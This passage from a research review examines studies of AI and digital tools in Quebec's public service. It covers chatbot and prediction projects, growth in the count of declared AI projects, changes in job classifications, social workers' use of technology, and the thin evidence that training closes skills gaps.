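Jacob and Souissi acknowledge that their results depend on the circumstances of each organisation. They did not interview users, so the evidence that applicants were satisfied comes from staff and from surveys on service quality. Anonymity probably helped employees speak freely, but it prevents outsiders from checking Alpha's figures. It also prevents readers from knowing whether later studies cover the same organisations. If they do, agreement between the studies would be weaker confirmation than it seems.

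Boudreau, a professor at ENAP, studied six AI initiatives in Quebec through about 40 interviews between February 2022 and April 2023. The initiatives include a COVID-19 chatbot on the government's main website, a voice transcription tool for the city of Laval's information line, and models that predict school dropout and fires in Montreal buildings. He found most of the initiatives among winners of a technology award and candidates for a public administration prize, so the sample favours projects considered successful. Only seven of the roughly 100 digital initiatives he identified contained any AI.

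His main finding is that the tool and the work have to adapt to each other. Agents in Laval had to speak more slowly and clearly, while developers had to train the software to recognise new words. He agrees with Jacob and Souissi that involving employees early is valuable and that experts are scarce. Montreal's fire model had not changed since 2019 because other city departments also needed the data scientist who built it. He also found that employees accepted tools more readily when organisations presented them as an aid and left staff some freedom to decide. Fire inspectors, for instance, may choose up to 20% of the buildings they visit, as long as they justify departing from the model. This seems to contradict the finding that staff accept autonomous tools fastest. A likely explanation is that Alpha's tool took over files employees had no time for, whereas the fire model was used to decide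 where inspectors went.

Boudreau also gives more attention to data and privacy. The dropout model, developed at the Val-des-Cerfs school service centre, used the records of 60,000 students. He quotes a 2018 press report that it had correctly identified 92% of the students who would drop out in the third year of secondary school. Like Alpha's error rate, this figure is not enough on its own, because a model that flagged every student would identify 100% of future dropouts. The number of students flagged wrongly also matters, since a child can be stuck with the label for years. In November 2022, Quebec's privacy regulator ordered the centre to inform parents whose children's records, with identities removed, had gone into the model, and the centre complied.

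More recent projects have met some of the same obstacles as the three organisations. In an internal note of November 2024, the ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique planned a chatbot for the government's main website by December 2026. According to CTV News' *Quebec scraps AI and automation projects in the public sector* (2026), the ministry confirmed in July that it had dropped the project and had never written the business case. It had also abandoned its two pilots on invoices and insurance enrolment, partly because newer technologies had become available. In 2024, the ministry had noted that suppliers' conditions prevented it from using private language models and that its approved cloud catalogue contained no ready-made AI product. The software it needed to read PDF documents was also expensive.

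The government is still pursuing chatbots. In L'Écho de Laval's *L'État québécois s'active sur le front de l'IA, soutient un haut fonctionnaire* (2026) ("Quebec is getting active on AI, a senior official maintains"), Jonathan Kelly, an assistant deputy minister, said that the error rate in a 2024 trial had been too high for public use. Public bodies are therefore using such assistants internally first, for example to help call-centre employees find answers. Beta's managers similarly chose a tool for agents over a robot for callers. Models have improved so much since the 2024 trial that it is a poor guide to what a chatbot could do now. Quebec has also announced partnerships with two AI companies, Cohere and Mistral, and a five-year agreement with Alberta. *Quebec and Alberta announce plan to work together to deploy AI* (Glorieux-Stryckman, 2026) reports that the agreement involves sharing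 knowledge but no money.

The number of declared projects has grown quickly. Lawarée and Chanut found 168 initiatives when they consulted the public inventory in January 2026, but *AI in Quebec's Public Administration*, by the economist Ulrich Djidonou, gives 168 as the count for 2024 and 258 as the count for 2025. By June 2026, Kelly said, 156 public bodies had declared at least 434.

| Count | Projects | Public bodies |
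|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 168 | 65 |
| 2025 | 258 | 82 |
| June 2026 | At least 434 | 156 |

Some of the growth may come from better reporting, because public bodies did not have to declare their projects until an order of February 2024. About half of the 2025 projects were in production, and most of the rest were in development. The Ministry of Cybersecurity and Digital Affairs' inventory, the *Public portrait of the uses of AI in the Quebec public administration*, leaves out cybersecurity projects and replaces product names with generic ones. It lists each project's category, status and expected benefits, but not its error rate or whether it makes decisions without a public servant, so readers cannot tell from it how many of these projects fall under the disclosure duty or whether any of them works as well as Alpha's tool. The Gouvernement du Québec (2026), citing the OECD, notes that few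 administrations systematically evaluate the effects of their AI.

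## Studies of public servants' jobs and skills

The interviews at Alpha, Beta and Delta were each about a single tool. Jacob and his colleagues have also studied whole occupations and what public servants need to learn. Their studies provide a fair amount of evidence on whether technology will change people's tasks, but very little on whether staff now lack the skills for the new tasks or whether training will close the gap. Discussions of this subject often treat these three claims as one, but each needs different evidence. A researcher can support the first by comparing the work before and after a new tool arrives. The second requires testing employees' skills against what their jobs demand, and the third requires comparing employees who took a course with similar employees who did not.

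### Tasks that shrink, change and appear

In *Évolution des métiers et corps d'emplois de la fonction publique* ("How public service occupations and job groups are changing", the chair's Cahier no. 10), Jacob and Souissi (2024) asked how digital transformation changes occupations and how large organisations adapt their job classifications. Between December 2022 and June 2023, they held 19 online interviews with 29 people in 13 organisations. The organisations were five Quebec ministries and public bodies, two public-sector unions, a Quebec municipality, two large private service companies, and three public administrations in Belgium, France and Switzerland.

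Many of the interviewees ran human resources, computing or innovation units, so the Cahier's information about clerks and accountants comes largely from people who manage or plan such jobs. The Cahier gives no count of how many jobs have changed, and its examples include both changes that have already happened and forecasts.

| Occupation | Work that shrinks | Work that grows or appears |
|---|---|---|
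| Accountant | Tasks that AI takes over | New ratios and new ways of analysing data |
| Archivist | Routine tasks | More strategic responsibilities |
| Data-entry clerk | Keying in transactions | None named; one organisation expects to abolish posts |
| Computer infrastructure staff | Buying disks and running local data centres | Managing cloud services, data security and legal questions |
| Court clerk (Europe) | Possibly the whole job, in future | Managing digital projects, still at the trial stage |

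Secretaries, for example, used to circulate documents in a signature book, file paper and keep a manager's calendar. They now send emails and file digital documents in specialised software, which they had to learn. They also have less to do for managers, who increasingly plan their own meetings and handle their own email. The government has since merged typists, receptionists and judicial assistants into the secretaries' job group, partly so that these employees could compete for posts previously closed to them.

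Some of the work has moved to managers instead of disappearing. One public organisation was introducing a finance and purchasing system in which managers, instead of clerks, would enter approvals. Interviewees described such changes as giving managers greater autonomy, but nobody measured how much time managers now spend on these tasks, and a manager's hour costs more than a clerk's. The same organisation expected to combine or abolish some posts, though its representative said they would not advertise this. This is less open than the communication the chair recommended in its 2022 study of AI.

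New jobs include cloud engineers, data scientists and scrum masters, who help small development teams work in short cycles. The interviewees disagreed about programmers. Some people had predicted the end of the occupation after seeing ChatGPT write code, but one interviewee thought such tools would change it only slightly. The change has clearly been larger than that, because AI has since taken over much of the coding, though people still direct and check the work.

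### Job classification and hiring

A job classification sorts posts by the type and difficulty of the work, and sets the pay scale and entry requirements for each class. Quebec's classification has 101 job groups and 246 classes for about 55,000 employees. The classes are deliberately broad, so that the government can move people to other work when their tasks disappear. But some descriptions are vague or very old. The description of one computing class still mentions punched cards, and a single group for research and planning officers includes historians, agronomists and tax specialists.

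Job classification can determine who benefits when technology changes a job. At the Sûreté du Québec, the provincial police, technical employees used to analyse fingerprints. Biometric technology took over much of the analysis, and the government abolished their post. The new fingerprint analyst needs a university degree and belongs to a professional class with a different union. The technical employees kept their job security but moved instead to a group that does electronic surveillance and administrative support for investigations. Archivists' work became more strategic, but their classification stayed the same.

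When the pay scales prevent ministries from offering computer specialists enough money, managers sometimes place these employees in a higher class than their work justifies. This may solve the recruitment problem, but it makes the classification a less reliable record of what people do.

In 2022 the Treasury Board Secretariat stopped letting candidates make up for a missing diploma with experience. For technical posts, two years of relevant experience had counted as one year of schooling. One interviewee called the change absurd when the government was struggling to recruit. Jacob and Souissi published this criticism of the Secretariat, which funds the chair, but also suggested that the change was meant to ensure that everyone in a job class meets the minimum requirements. They recommend that employers recognise continuing training and certificates from technology companies, since colleges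 and universities can barely keep up with new tools. That would probably require the Secretariat to relax its rule.

They also recommend regular updates, a participatory design process, and descriptions precise enough for employees to recognise their own jobs but general enough to last. Precision and generality are hard to combine. One large organisation cut its list from 1,500 jobs to 800 and then found the descriptions too general to forecast which skills it would need. Another created more specific classes, in one case splitting a class into six, which complicated recruitment. Quebec began a complete revision of its classification in 1990 but abandoned it because it was too large and complex. Since 2011 it has revised the classification piece by piece.

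Public employers and unions may already have better evidence of how tasks are changing. Every five years, they use a questionnaire to check that jobs are fairly paid, and it records employees' tasks and tools in some detail. Comparing successive rounds could show how much work has changed across the public service, which 19 interviews cannot do.

### Social workers' judgement and contact with users

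Jacob's team has examined social work more closely than any other profession. Jacob and Souissi (2022), in *Les intervenants sociaux face à la transformation numérique* ("Social workers and digital transformation"), reviewed international research on the subject. From 64 relevant studies of front-line public employees published between 2014 and 2021, they kept 25 that dealt with social workers, a term they use broadly enough to include employment advisers. Most of the 25 are qualitative and come from Europe, especially the Nordic countries. None is from Quebec. Representatives of the Secretariat commented on the research report from which the article came.

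Digital services change the social worker's role because users do more of the administrative work. A worker who used to assess a person's situation may now spend much of the appointment helping that person use a website. In Sweden, one system handles a third of social assistance applications on its own. Qualified staff check that it works, review the applications it refuses and deal with complaints, much as Alpha's employees do. The Swedish staff need to understand both social work and the software.

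The studies disagree about professional judgement. Some find that workers can exercise more judgement when they see how colleagues handled similar cases, while others find that mandatory steps make it harder to adapt decisions to each person. A French program, for instance, records each household's situation using a list of 375 items. Such a list can include a lost job, a separation and an unpaid rent bill without showing how one led to another.

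T. Snow's 2020 study of three decision tools used in child protection in the United States and England found that few workers relied on them completely. Workers liked a tool when it confirmed their own view, but were also willing to reconsider a decision. If agreement is the main reason they value a tool, the tool may make them more confident without making them more accurate. Several other studies found workers willing to get around a system when it conflicted with their professional convictions.

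Contact with users becomes quicker but not necessarily easier. Norwegian employment advisers who answered questions by chat worried about whether to use emoticons and whether to write "I" or "we". Users could also keep the messages and use them elsewhere. Because advisers were easier to reach, people asked them more questions, which could use up the time the technology saved. Some social workers used computerised procedures to keep users at a distance and justify their decisions.

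Jacob and Souissi recommend that organisations involve social workers in designing systems, explain how the systems work, and decide explicitly how much judgement to transfer to software. This advice fits the evidence reasonably well. Their suggestion that older workers may resist technology is less well supported because it rests on an article about the Spanish Red Cross that they list as a theoretical reflection. The studies focus mainly on employees, so they provide less evidence about whether users get better help.

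### Whether staff lack the skills

Both publications conclude that public servants need new skills. Cahier no. 10 describes digital skills as indispensable in every occupation. Even a municipal gardener now has to use email and book holidays on an intranet, and may soon have to program robot mowers. Employees who lose routine tasks will need to do more analysis and make recommendations from data. Social workers need to write clearly in quick, informal exchanges.

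Jacob and Souissi infer these needs from changes in the work and did not test what employees can already do. A new requirement does not create a skills gap if most employees already meet it or can learn to in an afternoon. For example, a secretary who has used email at home for 20 years may need help only with the filing software.

*Articuler numérique et leadership* ("Linking digital technology and leadership"), Demers's (2026) master's thesis at the Université du Québec à Rimouski, looked at skills more directly. Demers interviewed nine managers in Quebec's public service who were involved in digital projects. They assessed their own digital skills and described how these affected their leadership. The effect varied between managers and was not linear. Digital skills directly changed how some managers organised work and managed change, while for others they mainly helped their teams learn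 and work independently.

Demers qualifies the statement in Cahier no. 10 that everyone needs digital skills, because how much a skill helps depends on the manager's situation. However, the managers were judging themselves, and since they already run digital projects, they are probably more comfortable with technology than their colleagues.

Surveys reach more people but have similar limits. Ouellet (2024) surveyed 201 employees of one municipal administration in spring 2023. The employer's practices on technological change and skills development were partly associated with how employees reacted to change and how they perceived their digital skills. The survey took place only once, so it is unclear whether good management improved skills or confident employees thought better of their managers. Caron, Prud'homme and colleagues (2025) surveyed health professionals in Quebec for *Attitude du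 personnel clinique face à l’utilisation d’outils technologiques* ("Clinical staff's attitudes to using technological tools"). Those who felt involved in choosing technology, or had colleagues who were open to it, used it more. These findings support giving staff a say, but the survey measured attitudes and use, not competence. Neither survey covers the ministries that most concern Jacob's chair.

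Jacob has also worked with Daniel Caron, who leads the ENAP chair, on the shortage of specialists, a separate problem from a lack of skills among existing staff. Caron, Jacob and Caron (2022) first addressed it in the report *Accès à l'expertise en ressources informationnelles* ("Access to expertise in information resources"). In *Attraction et rétention du personnel en TI* ("Attracting and keeping IT staff"), Caron, Jacob and Nicolini (2025) reviewed what draws computer specialists to jobs in health and social services and keeps them there. They turned the results into a tool that measures how much each factor matters to these specialists. An employer could use it to find out whether higher pay would work better than, say, more interesting projects.

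### Whether training closes the gap

In *Pratiques en matière d'accompagnement et de formation d'employés* ("Practices for supporting and training employees", the chair's Cahier no. 4), Ouimet, Jacob and colleagues (2021), including the education specialist Nadia Naffi, looked for scientific evidence that training helps employees adapt to digital transformation. They carried out a systematic scoping review, a method that uses explicit search and selection rules to measure how much research exists on a broad subject.

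In September 2020, a search specialist ran queries in 15 databases and search engines. Two students then screened the results independently and settled their disagreements together. To be included, a study had to present data on the effects of training for employees in public organisations, schools or medium-sized and large service companies.

| Stage | Publications left |
|---|---|
| Records found | 2,001 |
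| Full articles read | 69 |
| Studies kept | 7 |

Four of the seven studies concerned teachers and three company employees. None took place in a government department or agency, none was Canadian, and none was a randomised trial, in which chance decides who receives the training.

The only study with a comparison group found that American primary teachers who took a training programme scored higher on integrating technology into their teaching than those who did not. But the two groups also differed in experience, the grades they taught and the number of subjects they taught, so the programme may not explain the result. Another study followed 109 teachers and found encouraging changes, but had no comparison group.

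The company studies are more useful for designing a course than for proving that it works. At a telecommunications and computing multinational, employees took a seven-week online course meant to take about two hours a week. Several ran out of time, and participants found the discussion forums artificial. A survey of 1,838 employees at Polish AI companies found that administrative staff preferred workshops and online courses, while programmers preferred simulations and short multimedia lessons. The study also compared companies' training methods with their patent counts, which are a poor measure of whether individual employees learned anything. The third study interviewed only eight people.

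The selection rules also affected the result. Ouimet and colleagues excluded courses taught entirely in person, so their review does not assess ordinary classroom courses. They also excluded a randomised trial with health workers in Malawi because they wanted countries comparable to Canada. The choice was defensible, but it removed the only randomised trial that met nearly all their other criteria. The search is now six years old, so later studies may have filled some of the gaps.

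Ouimet and colleagues conclude that no single method stands out and that one course is unlikely to suit everyone. They suggest combining knowledge of the technology with knowledge of the subject and of the employee's work. A general course on Microsoft Teams, for example, may teach a manager how to use the software without teaching them how to run a team that works from home.

The lack of evidence was inconvenient for the chair, because the digital academy that supports it trains public servants. The team recommends that the public service plan an impact evaluation with each new training programme, ideally as soon as it identifies the need for training. A ministry that cannot train everyone at once could choose the first participants at random and compare their work with that of the people still waiting.
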